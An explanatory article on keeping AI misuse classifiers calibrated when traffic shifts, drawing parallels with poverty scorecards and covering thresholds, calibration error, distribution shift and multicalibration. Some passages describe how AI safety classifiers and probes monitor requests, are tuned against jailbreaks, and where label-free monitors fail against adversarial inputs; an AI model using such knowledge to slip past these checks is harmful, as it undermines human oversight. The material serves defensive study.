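# Keeping AI risk classifiers calibrated when they move to new populations

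## Poverty scorecards, AI risk classifiers and the meanings of calibration

An AI risk classifier is a model that scores a request, a reply or a user's account for misuse or harm. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their chatbots and coding agents. When a score passes a threshold, the company blocks the request, hands it to a weaker model or sends it to a human reviewer. Engineers choose the threshold using data from particular users, in particular languages, at a particular time. If any of these changes, the same score can correspond to a different chance of harm, and a threshold that used to stop one harmless request in a thousand may stop twenty. Calibration means keeping scores matched to the chance of harm they are supposed to indicate, and thresholds matched to the error rates they were chosen to give.

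Governments have had a version of this problem for about four decades. Many want to pay aid to poor households but have no reliable record of who is poor, because most people work informally. So they use a proxy means test, a formula that predicts a household's consumption from easily observed traits, such as the roof or the size of the family, and they decide who receives aid based on the prediction. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) reports that at least fifty low- and middle-income countries target social programmes this way. The formulas become outdated, and officials apply them in places where the same traits indicate a different level of consumption. The record of the resulting errors is longer than any yet available for AI classifiers, and in one respect better, because a survey team can go back and measure what a household consumes.

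### From a survey to a poverty score

A proxy means test starts with an expensive survey of a small sample. For Myanmar's 2009/10 survey, interviewers visited 18,609 households twice, for about half a day each time, and asked about more than 450 consumption items. The questionnaire ran to 55 pages. These figures come from *A Simple Poverty Scorecard for Myanmar* (Schreiner, 2012), one of Schreiner's many country scorecards.

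Analysts then look for cheap traits that predict the expensive measurement. In the commonest version, which Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2016) examine in *A Poor Means Test?*, they fit a regression on the logarithm of consumption:

log yᵢ = α + β·xᵢ + εᵢ

Here yᵢ is consumption per person in household i, xᵢ is its list of traits (toilet, walls, cooking fuel, schooling of the household head and so on), β holds the weight on each trait, and εᵢ is what the traits don't explain. The analysts use their estimates of α and β to predict consumption for households that nobody surveyed. Across nine African countries, Brown and colleagues' basic version explained 53% of the variation in log consumption on average, which is typical of such formulas. Nearly half of the variation is therefore unexplained even before anything has had time to change.

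The alternative is a logit regression, which predicts the chance that a household falls below a given poverty line. The World Bank's book *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* notes that this requires a separate model for each poverty line, whereas one prediction of consumption can be used with any line.

A poverty scorecard is a short, points-based tool built much like a proxy means test. Schreiner reserves the latter term for the tools of national governments and builds scorecards for local organisations. For Myanmar, he chose ten indicators from about 130 candidates, adding them one at a time using logit regressions and his own judgement. He then converted the regression weights into whole numbers, so that totals run from 0 (most likely poor) to 100 (least likely). Kshirsagar, Ramanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Household poverty classification in data-scarce environments*, give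 an explicit rule for this conversion, in which each weight is multiplied by 100, divided by the highest total that any household reaches, and rounded. In their Zambian scorecard, a thatched roof earns 0 points, iron sheets 7 and cement 10.

Five of the ten Myanmar indicators appear below with some of their possible answers. The household in the last column is invented.

| Indicator | Points for some of the answers | Example household |
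|---|---|---|
| Household members | eight or more 0; five 14; one or two 34 | five: 14 |
| Schooling of female head or spouse | none 1; third to fifth standard 8; sixth or higher 9 | fourth standard: 8 |
| Outer walls | thatch 0; bamboo 2; baked brick and cement 9 | bamboo: 2 |
| Television | no 0; yes 9 | no: 0 |
| Vehicle | none 0; bicycle 4; motorcycle 8 | bicycle: 4 |

Suppose this family also has one room, an earth floor, an open cooking fire, no cupboard and no land to farm. Those answers add no points, so the total is 28.

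A score of 28 has no units by itself. To convert scores into poverty likelihoods, Schreiner used the same half of the survey that he had used to build the scorecard. After weighting, it had 9,428 households with scores from 25 to 29, of which 3,922 (41.6%) were below the national poverty line. The family's poverty likelihood is therefore 41.6%, which a field worker reads off a printed table. Each scorecard needs its own table. *A Simple Poverty Scorecard for Bangladesh* (Schreiner, 2013) uses ten different questions, and the same band there corresponds to 50.4% on the upper national line.

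Schreiner kept the other half of the Myanmar survey to check the table. In that half, the table's figure for the 25–29 band was 8.2 percentage points too high, although both halves came from the same country, year and interviewers. Some of the error that people later blame on a changed population will be ordinary sampling error of this kind.

The last steps are to choose a cut-off and score everyone. In Pakistan, a household qualifies for the Benazir Income Support Programme, the main cash-transfer scheme, with a score of 32 or below out of 100, according to the EU's asylum agency, the EUAA. The scores sit in a national registry that covered 40 million families by 2025, or 84% of households, according to the World Bank's *Mind the Gap* (2025). In practice, consumption is measured only for the survey sample. According to *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), this is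 because trustworthy income data cost too much to collect from every applicant, and applicants have good reason to under-report.

### The same steps in an AI risk classifier

Where a poverty scorecard relies on a survey, an AI company relies on labelled examples, which are requests and replies that a person or an automated system has marked as harmful or harmless. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, generates many of its examples. According to its paper *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, staff write rules about what is allowed, and language models produce synthetic training data from those rules. For example, the rules allow college chemistry homework but prohibit help with synthesising the most tightly restricted chemicals.

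Synthetic examples are a weaker starting point than a household survey. Myanmar's 18,609 households were a sample of the population that the scorecard would serve, but synthetic examples are not a sample of any real traffic, so a classifier trained on them moves to a new population on its first day in use. The labels also differ, because an interviewer can add up a household's consumption, while "harmful" is a judgement under a written policy that can change.

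Training on the examples produces a model that gives each new case a score, usually between 0 and 1. Some of these models are guard models, which developers build from a language model. Others are probes, small classifiers that take the main model's internal activations as input and so need almost no extra computation. OpenAI's free moderation model returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm, according to the company's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, suggests using the flag for a first decision and the scores for tasks such as routing cases and filling human-review queues.

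The next step is to choose a threshold, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one way to do it. The researchers tried combinations of thresholds for two classifiers, one on the user's input and one on the model's output. They kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) within set limits on false alarms. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the false-alarm rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points for multi-turn conversations and could be at most 5% for single-turn queries. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look suspicious, it could rise by at most 5 points.

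Systems respond differently to a score above the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company runs classifiers on every request to its Fable 5 model and sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. Often the first response is a further check. In Anthropic's two-stage system, a probe that takes little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Because a first-stage flag doesn't block the request, the company can tolerate more false alarms there. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google's researchers set two thresholds on a probe's score and send the cases in between to a language model. Each added stage brings another threshold that can become miscalibrated.

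### Ranking, probabilities and thresholds

A score can "work" in several senses, and the differences matter once the population changes. The simplest is ranking, which means that harmful cases get higher scores than harmless ones. Probability calibration means that scores match frequencies, so that 70% of the cases scored 0.7 are harmful. Threshold calibration means that the cut-off produces a chosen error rate in use, such as flagging 1% of harmless requests.

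A score can rank cases perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose 10 of 100 requests are harmful, and a classifier gives each harmful request a score of 0.4 and each harmless one 0.2. The ranking is perfect because every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one. But the scores are wrong as probabilities, because all of the requests at 0.4 are harmful and none of those at 0.2 are. A company that blocks requests scoring above 0.5 will catch none of the harmful ones, while a company that blocks above 0.3 will catch them all with no false alarms and may never notice that the probabilities are wrong. A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated but unable to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, as it would be if it gave all 100 requests a score of 0.1.

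The usual measure of probability calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the cases into bins by score, compare the average score in each bin with the share of cases that turned out harmful, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |h_b − s_b|

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b, N the total, h_b the share harmful and s_b the mean score. With invented numbers for 1,000 requests:

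| Score range | Requests | Mean score | Harmful | Share harmful | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.33 | 800 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.032 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 150 | 0.50 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| above 0.67 | 50 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.015 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.092, or 9.2%. A company would act on the top bin, where the scores overstate the risk by 30 percentage points, yet that bin contributes less to the total than the bottom bin, where the gap is 4 points. When most traffic is harmless, ECE mostly measures calibration on requests that nobody was going to block.

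*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) uses a slightly different version of the sum, which compares the model's confidence in the label it picked with the share of labels that were right. A score of 0.1 then counts as 90% confidence that the request is harmless. This puts very low and very high scores in the same bin, where errors in opposite directions can cancel.

By this measure, guard models have done poorly even on public benchmarks. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), the lowest average ECE was 14.4% for judging prompts and 11.4% for judging replies, and several models made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%. The problem persists in stronger models. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard was among the best at telling safe from unsafe text, but its confidence was less reliable than that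 of weaker classifiers. The same researchers also count the share of all cases that a model gets wrong with confidence above 90%, which is closer to what a company deploying a guard would worry about.

Miscalibrated probabilities are sometimes easy to fix. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that temperature scaling reduced one guard model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.3% to 1.5%. This method divides the model's raw outputs by a single number, the temperature, before they are converted to probabilities. It moves all the scores either towards 0.5 or away from it without changing the order of the cases, so it can't correct poor ranking.

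Rescaling scores cannot fix every threshold failure. The same researchers tested a guard model that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. With nearly every case tied, they had almost no choice of cut-off. When they allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless cases, the model's ability to catch harmful ones fell to about a tenth of its usual level.

Poverty formulas based on regression give predictions that bunch towards the average, so very poor households look less poor than they are. Brown and colleagues drew a line below which 20% of people actually lived, and found that the formula put only 8% of people below it on average, and nobody in Mali. Selecting the 20% of people with the lowest predictions avoids this problem and requires only a decent ranking, so a programme with a fixed number of places can tolerate inaccurate probabilities. Accurate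 probabilities are still necessary for an agency that adds up likelihoods to estimate a region's poverty rate, and a company that promises to refuse no more than a set share of harmless requests needs a threshold that keeps refusals within that share.

### Matching the error rates

Economists who study targeting call a household that gets aid without being poor an inclusion error, and a poor household that the formula leaves out an exclusion error. In AI classification, these are a false positive and a false negative. The individual errors correspond, but the error rates don't, because the two fields use different denominators.

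Schreiner's figures for Myanmar show the difference. With a cut-off at 29 points, 11.2% of all households were poor and selected, 10.0% were poor but not selected, 11.6% were selected but not poor, and 67.1% were neither.

| Rate | Poverty term | AI term | Myanmar, cut-off 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, as a share of the poor (or harmful) | exclusion error | one minus the detection rate | 10.0 ÷ 21.2 = 47% |
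| Wrongly selected, as a share of those selected | inclusion error | one minus precision | 11.6 ÷ 22.8 = 51% |
| Wrongly selected, as a share of the non-poor (or harmless) | seldom used | false-positive rate | 11.6 ÷ 78.7 = 15% |

The same wrongly selected households give an inclusion error of 51% but a false-positive rate of 15%. Anyone who mistakes a poverty study's inclusion error for a false-positive rate will think the scorecard is far worse than it is.

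Brown and colleagues show that when the number of places equals the number of poor households, the inclusion and exclusion errors are equal, because every poor household left out is replaced by one that isn't poor. They call this shared figure the targeting error rate. The false-positive rate is the targeting error rate times H/(1 − H), where H is the poverty rate. At a poverty rate of 20%, a targeting error rate of 40% means a false-positive rate of 10%.

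AI companies operate at much lower rates. Anthropic reports that its two-stage system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic, about one three-hundredth of the Myanmar rate. A threshold set for such a low rate depends on very few cases, so small changes in traffic can shift it proportionally by a large amount.

Errors also harm different people in the two fields. A household that gets aid by mistake benefits at the aid program's expense, whereas a biologist whose harmless request is blocked loses out directly. When a poverty scorecard misses a poor household, that household goes without aid, but when a risk classifier misses a misuser, the victims are whoever that person goes on to hurt.

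### What counts as a new population

A population here is the set of cases to which someone applies a score, defined by the people, the language they write in, the product they use and the period. If any of these changes, the population is new, even if the formula stays the same. The new population may differ in how common harm or poverty is, in its mix of cases, or in what a given trait implies. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* gives the example of an air conditioner, which is a sign of prosperity where summers are very hot but a much weaker sign where they are mild. Indonesia went as far as building some 500 separate models, one per district.

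A scorecard can lose its calibration through the passage of time alone. When Schreiner replaced a Bangladesh scorecard built on 2005 data with one built on 2010 data, he told users to drop the old one and warned that the new one would also be inaccurate after 2010 or in a different population. *Moving targets*, a later paper by Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, uses surveys from six countries to study when such formulas need updating.

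A change of product can have the same effect on an AI classifier, even if its users stay the same. Google's researchers measure false-positive rates separately for short prompts and for long documents or sessions. They used random long-context traffic only for testing, not for training or validation.

Sometimes an agency keeps the score and moves the cut-off for one population. In June 2026 Pakistan's minister for poverty alleviation told parliament that the eligibility threshold in Balochistan had risen from 32 to 60 to reach more deserving households, according to the Press Information Department's *Federal Minister Syed Imran Ahmed Shah Addresses National Assembly* (2026). The announcement gives no error rate at either cut-off. Only a new survey of consumption in Balochistan could show whether 60 is well calibrated there or just more generous.

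## What probability theory predicts when the population changes

Pakistan's government raised the eligibility cut-off in Balochistan and kept the same formula. Whether a repair like that can work depends on how the new population differs from the old one. Write x for everything the score can draw on (a household's traits, the text of a request) and y for the truth, which is 1 for a poor household or a harmful request and 0 otherwise. Let p stand for probabilities in the population where someone built and tuned the score, and q for probabilities in the population where it is now in use. The probability of meeting a case with input x and truth y can be split in two ways:

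p(x, y) = p(y) · p(x | y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) defines two kinds of shift by the conditional distribution that stays fixed. Under label shift, the prevalence of harmful requests changes but q(x | y) = p(x | y), so harmful requests look the same as before. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but q(y | x) = p(y | x), so any given request is as likely to be harmful as before. Under a third kind, concept shift, q(y | x) differs from p(y | x), so the same request may be more or less likely to be harmful than before.

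The definitions overlap a little, because label shift also changes p(y | x). Lipton and colleagues give the example of a cough, which is normally weak evidence of pneumonia but becomes much stronger evidence during an epidemic. Label shift can be corrected because it multiplies the odds of harm by the same factor for every input. The term "concept shift" is best kept for changes in p(y | x) that don't follow this rule. The examples below are invented.

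| Shift | Poverty example | AI example | Repair without new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A scorecard moves to a province with twice as many poor households, who live as the poor do elsewhere | A free tier attracts more misusers, who ask what earlier misusers asked | Yes, if the detection and false-positive rates carry over |
| Covariate | A programme expands into towns with more brick houses, and a given kind of household is as likely to be poor as before | A contract with schools brings far more chemistry homework, and a given question is as likely to be harmful as before | Yes, if the old labelled data include every kind of case found in the new population |
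| Concept | Food prices jump, and families with the same roofs and schooling fall below the poverty line | The company rewrites its policy, and requests that it used to allow now count as harmful | No |

A team can correct for covariate shift by reweighting its old data. It counts each old labelled case w(x) = q(x)/p(x) times, so that the old sample reflects the new mix, and then measures error rates or retrains on the weighted sample. Suppose half of the old requests came through a company's app and half through its programming interface (API), while nine-tenths of the new ones come through the API. Each old API request then counts 1.8 times and each old app request 0.2 times. If the old sample had no API requests, reweighting could not correct for their absence.

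Which assumption is more believable depends partly on what causes what. Lipton and colleagues cite earlier work that links label shift to problems where the true label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift to problems where the inputs cause the label. A misuser's intent shapes the wording of the request, which favours label shift for AI risk classifiers. Neither assumption fits poverty scorecards cleanly, because schooling raises a household's consumption but higher consumption makes the household more likely to own a television.

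### Precision and the base rate

A classifier with a fixed threshold has a detection rate d and a false-positive rate f. Label shift leaves both alone, because d depends only on what harmful cases look like and f only on what harmless ones look like. Precision does change. If prevalence is π, then a share dπ of all cases is both harmful and flagged, and a share f(1 − π) is harmless and flagged. Bayes' rule gives

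precision = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Here is the result for 100,000 requests, with 90% detection and a 1% false-positive rate:

| Prevalence | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |

The classifier has the same detection and false-positive rates in both rows. The reviewers' queue shrinks by less than half, from 1,890 cases to 1,089, while the number of harmful cases in it falls by 90%. To restore precision to 48% at the same detection rate, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.1%.

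The same arithmetic applies to Schreiner's Myanmar scorecard, which at a cut-off of 29 had a detection rate of 53% and a false-positive rate of 15%. About 21% of households were poor, and the inclusion error was 51%. If the detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, the inclusion error would be about 72% in a region where 10% of households were poor and about 30% where 40% were poor. A difference in inclusion error between two countries therefore partly reflects any difference in their poverty rates.

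A pure label shift doesn't affect whether a company keeps its promise to refuse at most 1% of harmless requests, but a company that staffs its review team on the assumption that half of flagged cases are real needs to update that assumption.

### Correcting scores for a new prevalence

Scores that people read as probabilities also need correcting. In the old population, the odds that input x is harmful are

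p(1 | x) / p(0 | x) = [p(x | 1) / p(x | 0)] · [π / (1 − π)]

Under label shift the first bracket is the same in the new population, and only the prevalence changes, from π to π′. Dividing the new odds by the old ones removes the first bracket, and taking logarithms gives

logit q(1 | x) = logit p(1 | x) + logit π′ − logit π

where logit a = log(a / (1 − a)). Every score moves by the same amount on the log-odds scale.

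Suppose a company tuned its classifier where 5% of requests were harmful and now uses it where 0.5% are. The odds that a request is harmful have fallen from 1/19 to 1/199, so the odds for every score must be multiplied by 19/199, or about 0.095. A score of 0.5 has odds of 1, which become 0.095, a probability of about 0.09. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.46. If the company wants to block requests that are more likely harmful than not, it has to raise its cut-off on the old scale from 0.5 to about 0.91.

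The same problem can exist before the population changes. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker point out in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* that a classifier's probabilities depend on the prevalence of each class in its training data, which developers often don't match to real-world prevalence. If a classifier is trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a probability of only 0.09 in traffic where one request in a thousand is harmful.

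The formula needs the new prevalence, which may be unknown. One standard method estimates it by correcting every score with a guessed prevalence, taking the average of the corrected scores as the next guess, and repeating until the guess stops changing. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) proves that this procedure reaches the best-fitting estimate and reports that it matched or beat competing methods on image and eye-disease data, provided that the original scores were well calibrated. Temperature scaling often did not calibrate the scores well enough, and the best results came from calibration methods that could also shift the scores towards one class. Guard models that put nearly all of their scores at 0 or 1 would be poor candidates for these methods.

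### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

A simpler estimate uses only the share of cases that the classifier flags. Call that flag rate r. It consists of true and false alarms, r = dπ′ + f(1 − π′), and solving for prevalence gives

π′ = (r − f) / (d − f)

Lipton and colleagues prove that a version of this estimator for any number of classes converges on the right answer as the data grow. The classifier can be biased or badly calibrated, but it must flag harmful cases at a different rate from harmless ones, or the formula divides by zero. The old data must also contain every class, and the shift must be a pure label shift. Epidemiologists had a form of the estimator by 1966.

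Lipton and colleagues' motivating example is a pneumonia classifier trained where 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, it suddenly flags 5% of patients. Suppose it detects 80% of cases and has a false-positive rate of 0.02%, which fits the 0.1% flag rate of earlier months. The estimated prevalence in January is then (5% − 0.02%) / (80% − 0.02%), or about 6.2%. This is higher than the flag rate because the classifier misses a fifth of the cases.

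Suppose the AI classifier with 90% detection has its false-positive rate double from 1% to 2% without anyone noticing, perhaps because of a new group of harmless users. True prevalence is 0.1%, so the flag rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 99.9%, or about 2.09%. The company still believes the false-positive rate is 1%, so it estimates prevalence as (2.09% − 1%) / 89%, or about 1.2%, which is twelve times the true prevalence.

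The mistake gets worse if the company then uses that figure to correct its scores. If the classifier was tuned at 0.1% prevalence, adding the harmless newcomers would cause the log-odds formula to multiply every request's estimated odds of harm by about twelve, raising a score of 0.10 to 0.58.

If the false-positive rate had instead fallen to 0.5%, the formula would have returned a prevalence of about −0.5%. An analyst would know that a negative prevalence is wrong, but could mistake an estimate of 1.2% for a real surge.

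Poverty programmes can tolerate much more error in the false-positive rate. In the Myanmar example, an unnoticed rise of one percentage point in that rate would move the estimated poverty rate from about 21% to about 23%. When harm is rare, almost all flags are false alarms, and a small error in the false-positive rate can shift the estimate by far more than the true rate of harm.

### When the unlabelled data fit several explanations

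The new traffic alone is often not enough to tell which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose that 10% of old requests were harmful, and that 80% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones named a restricted chemical. Then 17% of all old requests named one, and 47% of those that did were harmful. In the new traffic, 31% of requests name one.

Under label shift, prevalence has risen to 30%, and 77% of the requests naming a chemical are harmful. Under covariate shift, each kind of request is as risky as before, so 47% of the requests naming a chemical are still harmful and prevalence is about 16%. Both explanations fit the unlabelled data perfectly, so the company can't tell which is right by collecting more of it.

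*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, even with complete knowledge of the old population and the new mix of inputs, one can calculate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new population only if an assumption about the shift determines q(y | x). The paper also constructs a case in which assuming covariate shift and assuming label shift give different error rates for every possible classifier, so any method that is right under one assumption is wrong under the other.

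Concept shift can be worse, because it may leave the unlabelled data unchanged. After a jump in food prices, a family still has the same roof, schooling and number of children, and therefore the same score. Suppose q(x) = p(x) while q(y | x) has changed. A monitor without labels receives only inputs and scores computed from them, so its data have the same distribution as before. Any test it runs, whatever the statistic or sample size, will raise the alarm exactly as often as it would have without the shift.

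Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested this case on 1.37 million consumer loans. When the link between borrowers and outcomes was altered but the borrowers' features were left alone, four monitors of features and scores showed zero change in every period. This result was almost inevitable because none of the monitors used the outcomes, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't add evidence for it.

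Many real concept shifts also change the inputs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) treats these mixed cases as detectable, and an alarm may be enough to prompt a company to collect labels. But the alarm responds to the change in inputs, so it can't show how much the relationship between inputs and labels has changed.

Label-free estimates can still do well in practice. Garg and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold on old data so that the share of cases above it equals the classifier's accuracy. The share of new cases above the same threshold is then the estimate of accuracy on the new data. Across a range of image and text benchmarks, this method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. This is good evidence that the method works for shifts in which models become less confident as they become less accurate, but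 it is weak reassurance against someone who searches for harmful requests that a classifier confidently calls harmless.

### Calibrating over many subgroups at once

Under covariate shift, a score that equalled p(y | x) for every input would stay calibrated under any new mix of inputs. But real scores only approximate p(y | x), and they can be calibrated on average because their errors cancel. In the example of the company with an app and an API, suppose that among requests scoring 0.3, 10% of those from the app and 50% of those from the API are harmful. If each source supplies half of these requests, 30% are harmful and the score looks perfectly calibrated. When the API's share rises to nine-tenths, 46% are harmful, but the score is still 0.3.

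Multicalibration aims to remove such hidden errors in advance. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a standard of fairness. It applies to a collection C of groups, which may overlap and may number in the millions, such as every combination of four traits. A score is α-multicalibrated on C if, within each group and at each score level v, the average outcome is within α of v, except for a small fraction of cases in combinations of group and score level too small to check. In the example, a score calibrated separately for app and API requests would give the two kinds 0.1 and 0.5, and it would stay calibrated however their proportions changed.

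The algorithm starts with any score. It searches for a group and score level where the average truth differs from the score by too much, moves those scores towards the truth, and searches again until it finds no more violations. The number of labelled cases that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove sufficient grows in proportion to

log|C| / (α^5.5 · γ^1.5)

where |C| is the number of groups and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Extra groups are cheap, since going from a thousand to a million only doubles the requirement. Halving the smallest group size nearly triples it, and halving the tolerance α multiplies it by about 45. These are guarantees for the worst case, and real data may need far fewer labels.

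Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the extra calibration barely reduces accuracy, with squared error at most 6α above that of the best model in any chosen comparison set. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, found a small loss of accuracy in simulations when they divided limited data into many groups and score bands, because the algorithm began fitting noise. Stopping it early limited this problem. They also found that a flexible model could have better overall accuracy than a simple linear one but larger errors within groups, so errors within groups need to be checked separately.

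### What carries over to an unseen population

Kim, Kern and colleagues, in *Universal adaptability*, turned this fairness standard into a guarantee about populations that nobody has sampled yet. Recall the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), which makes the old population imitate the new one. If q(y | x) = p(y | x), the gap between the true prevalence in the new population and the average score there is

E_q[y] − E_q[s(x)] = E_p[w(x) · (y − s(x))]

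where s(x) is the score and E_p and E_q are averages over the old and new populations. The right-hand side involves only old data. So a team can list many possible weightings in advance and adjust the score until this quantity is below α for all of them. Whichever population then turns up, the average score will be within α of the true prevalence, as long as the population's weighting was on the list. When it wasn't, Kim and colleagues' theorem bounds the error by that of the best reweighting on the list, plus α, plus a term for how badly that reweighting fits. They call this property universal adaptability. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the idea from averages to individual predictions and their uncertainty.

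Kim and colleagues tested it by using one US health survey to predict deaths over 15 years among the respondents of another. The true death rate in the second survey was 17.6%, and the estimates missed it by these amounts:

| Method | Error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Assume the first survey's rate | 10.1 |
| Reweight the first survey to match the second | 2.4 |
| Ordinary machine-learning model (random forest) | 1.1 |
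| The same model after multicalibration | 0.5 |

Most of the gain came from using any prediction model. Multicalibration helped more in some subgroups. For women, it reduced the model's error from 2.4 percentage points to 0.9. The weakest result was for people aged 18 to 24. Only 2.2% of them died, and the multicalibrated estimate was off by 1.8 percentage points, or 79% of the true rate.

In a second experiment, the results depended heavily on the list of weightings. Kim and colleagues took online interviews about voting and exaggerated the differences between respondents and the public, using several formulas for the shift. A model calibrated against smooth, linear weightings performed well. One calibrated against decision trees (sequences of yes-or-no splits) did well when the shift also followed a tree, but made considerable errors when the shift followed a logistic formula.

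The guarantee doesn't cover concept shift or label shift, because the proof requires q(y | x) = p(y | x). A score calibrated across every group in C therefore still needs the log-odds correction when misusers become more common within those groups. The guarantee also can't cover kinds of cases missing from the old data, such as requests in a language with no labelled examples.

A correct average doesn't guarantee a correct threshold, because scores could be too high for risky requests and too low for safe ones and still average out. Ye and Li prove that calibration at each score level also carries over if the team has imposed it for every weighting on its list, with an added error that depends on how far the true weighting is from the nearest one listed. Even if every score is still right as a probability, the false-positive rate can change. Suppose a classifier flags 0.5% of ordinary harmless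 requests and 5% of harmless chemistry questions, and chemistry questions grow from 2% to 30% of harmless traffic. The false-positive rate then triples, from 0.6% to 1.9%. If the scores are right, the company can estimate the new rate without labels by adding up 1 − s, where s is a request's score, over the flagged requests and dividing by the same sum over all requests.

The tolerance α matters most when harm is rare. Ye and Li show that if the new population is one subgroup of the old one, the error bound becomes α divided by that subgroup's share of the old population. A tolerance of 0.1 percentage points therefore becomes 5 points for a subgroup that made up 2% of the old traffic. An error of 5 points might be acceptable when estimating a poverty rate of 40%. But if one request in a thousand is harmful, even a tolerance of one percentage point is useless, because a classifier that scored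 every request at zero could meet it.

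## Household panel surveys of ageing scorecards

How quickly a score loses accuracy depends on how quickly the population changes, so it has to be measured and can't be derived from theory alone. Poverty researchers can measure it with panel surveys, which return to the same households every year or at longer intervals and record their traits and consumption each time. They can fit a proxy means test to an early round, apply it to a later one and count the mistakes.

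Governments are slow to update their tests. *Targeting Social Protection Programs with Machine Learning and Digital Data* (Aiken, 2024) reports that most large programmes aim to reassess households every two or three years but take five to eight. Some countries use what *Global Insights on Social Registries* (Guven, Yeachuri and Almenfi, 2025) calls a static registry, which officials fill through occasional mass surveys and otherwise close to registration. A family that loses its income the year after a survey may wait many years before anyone records the change.

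### Old formulas and old facts

*Moving targets*, by Aiken and colleagues, is the broadest measurement of this decay. It uses panels from Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Peru, Tanzania and Uganda, each with three to five rounds between 2008 and 2019. In each country, the researchers fitted the usual regression of log consumption to a random three-quarters of the households and tested it on the rest, averaging the results over 100 random splits. They calculated the targeting error rate for programmes aimed at the poorest 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of households.

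A proxy means test can be out of date in two ways. The formula may be old, which causes model decay, or the facts recorded about each household may be old, which causes data decay. Because a panel has formulas, facts and consumption for several years, researchers can mix them. With invented years, the combinations look like this:

| Year of the formula | Year of the household facts | Year of the consumption to predict | Source of any extra error |
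|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2015 | 2015 | none (fresh baseline) |
| 2015 | 2010 | 2015 | five years of data decay |
| 2010 | 2015 | 2015 | five years of model decay |
| 2010 | 2010 | 2015 | both |

For the last combination, in four African countries, Aiken and colleagues found that the targeting error rate rose from a fresh baseline of 42.4% by an average of 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. Across all six countries, their estimates ranged from 1.5 to 1.9 points a year, depending on the share of households the programme aimed to reach.

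At 1.7 points a year, an error rate of 42% rises to about 51% after five years and 56% after eight. Aiken and colleagues call this a 19–32% decline in accuracy, which is the increase in the error rate relative to its starting level. These figures apply just before an update, when the data are oldest. Averaged over a whole cycle of five to eight years, the extra error would be about half as large, or four to seven points.

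The yearly increase also varied widely between countries. For a programme covering 30% of households, it was 0.8 points in Tanzania and 3.9 in Uganda. Some of that gap may be noise, since the Tanzanian panel had only 424 households, and the poorest 30% of them are 127 households. The full draft, from September 2023, is labelled "preliminary", and Aiken lists the study as a working paper, so the country figures in particular could change.

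### Why old facts did more damage

Ageing household data increased targeting errors about three times as much as an ageing formula did. In the draft's figures for a programme covering 30% of households, each year of age added 1.85 points to the targeting error rate for the data and 0.65 points for the formula. These add up to more than 1.7 because the two effects overlap. An old formula suits old data better than a new formula does, so a government that refits its formula but applies it to a six-year-old registry will reduce its error rate by less than 0.65 points for each year of the old formula's age.

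Aiken and colleagues cite work by Kidd and colleagues in Rwanda, where at least one recorded trait changed for 99.9% of households over four years, and household size changed for 87%. Changes in household size probably account for part of the data decay, because the formula predicts consumption per person. If two relatives move in with a family of four and total spending stays the same, consumption per person falls by a third, but a registry that still lists four people won't reflect the drop.

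The three-to-one ratio applies to targeting errors and to the ranking of households. R², the share of variation in consumption that the formula explains, fell at nearly the same rate from both kinds of decay, by 5.4 points a year with old facts and 4.8 with old formulas. This is probably because R² also penalises predictions that are too high or too low for everyone, which make no difference to a programme with a fixed number of places.

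A programme with a fixed cut-off doesn't have that protection. In Pakistan's cash-transfer scheme, for example, if every prediction were too low, families who should not qualify would get in. Aiken and colleagues tested only programmes with a fixed number of places, so their results probably understate the harm an old formula does when the cut-off is fixed.

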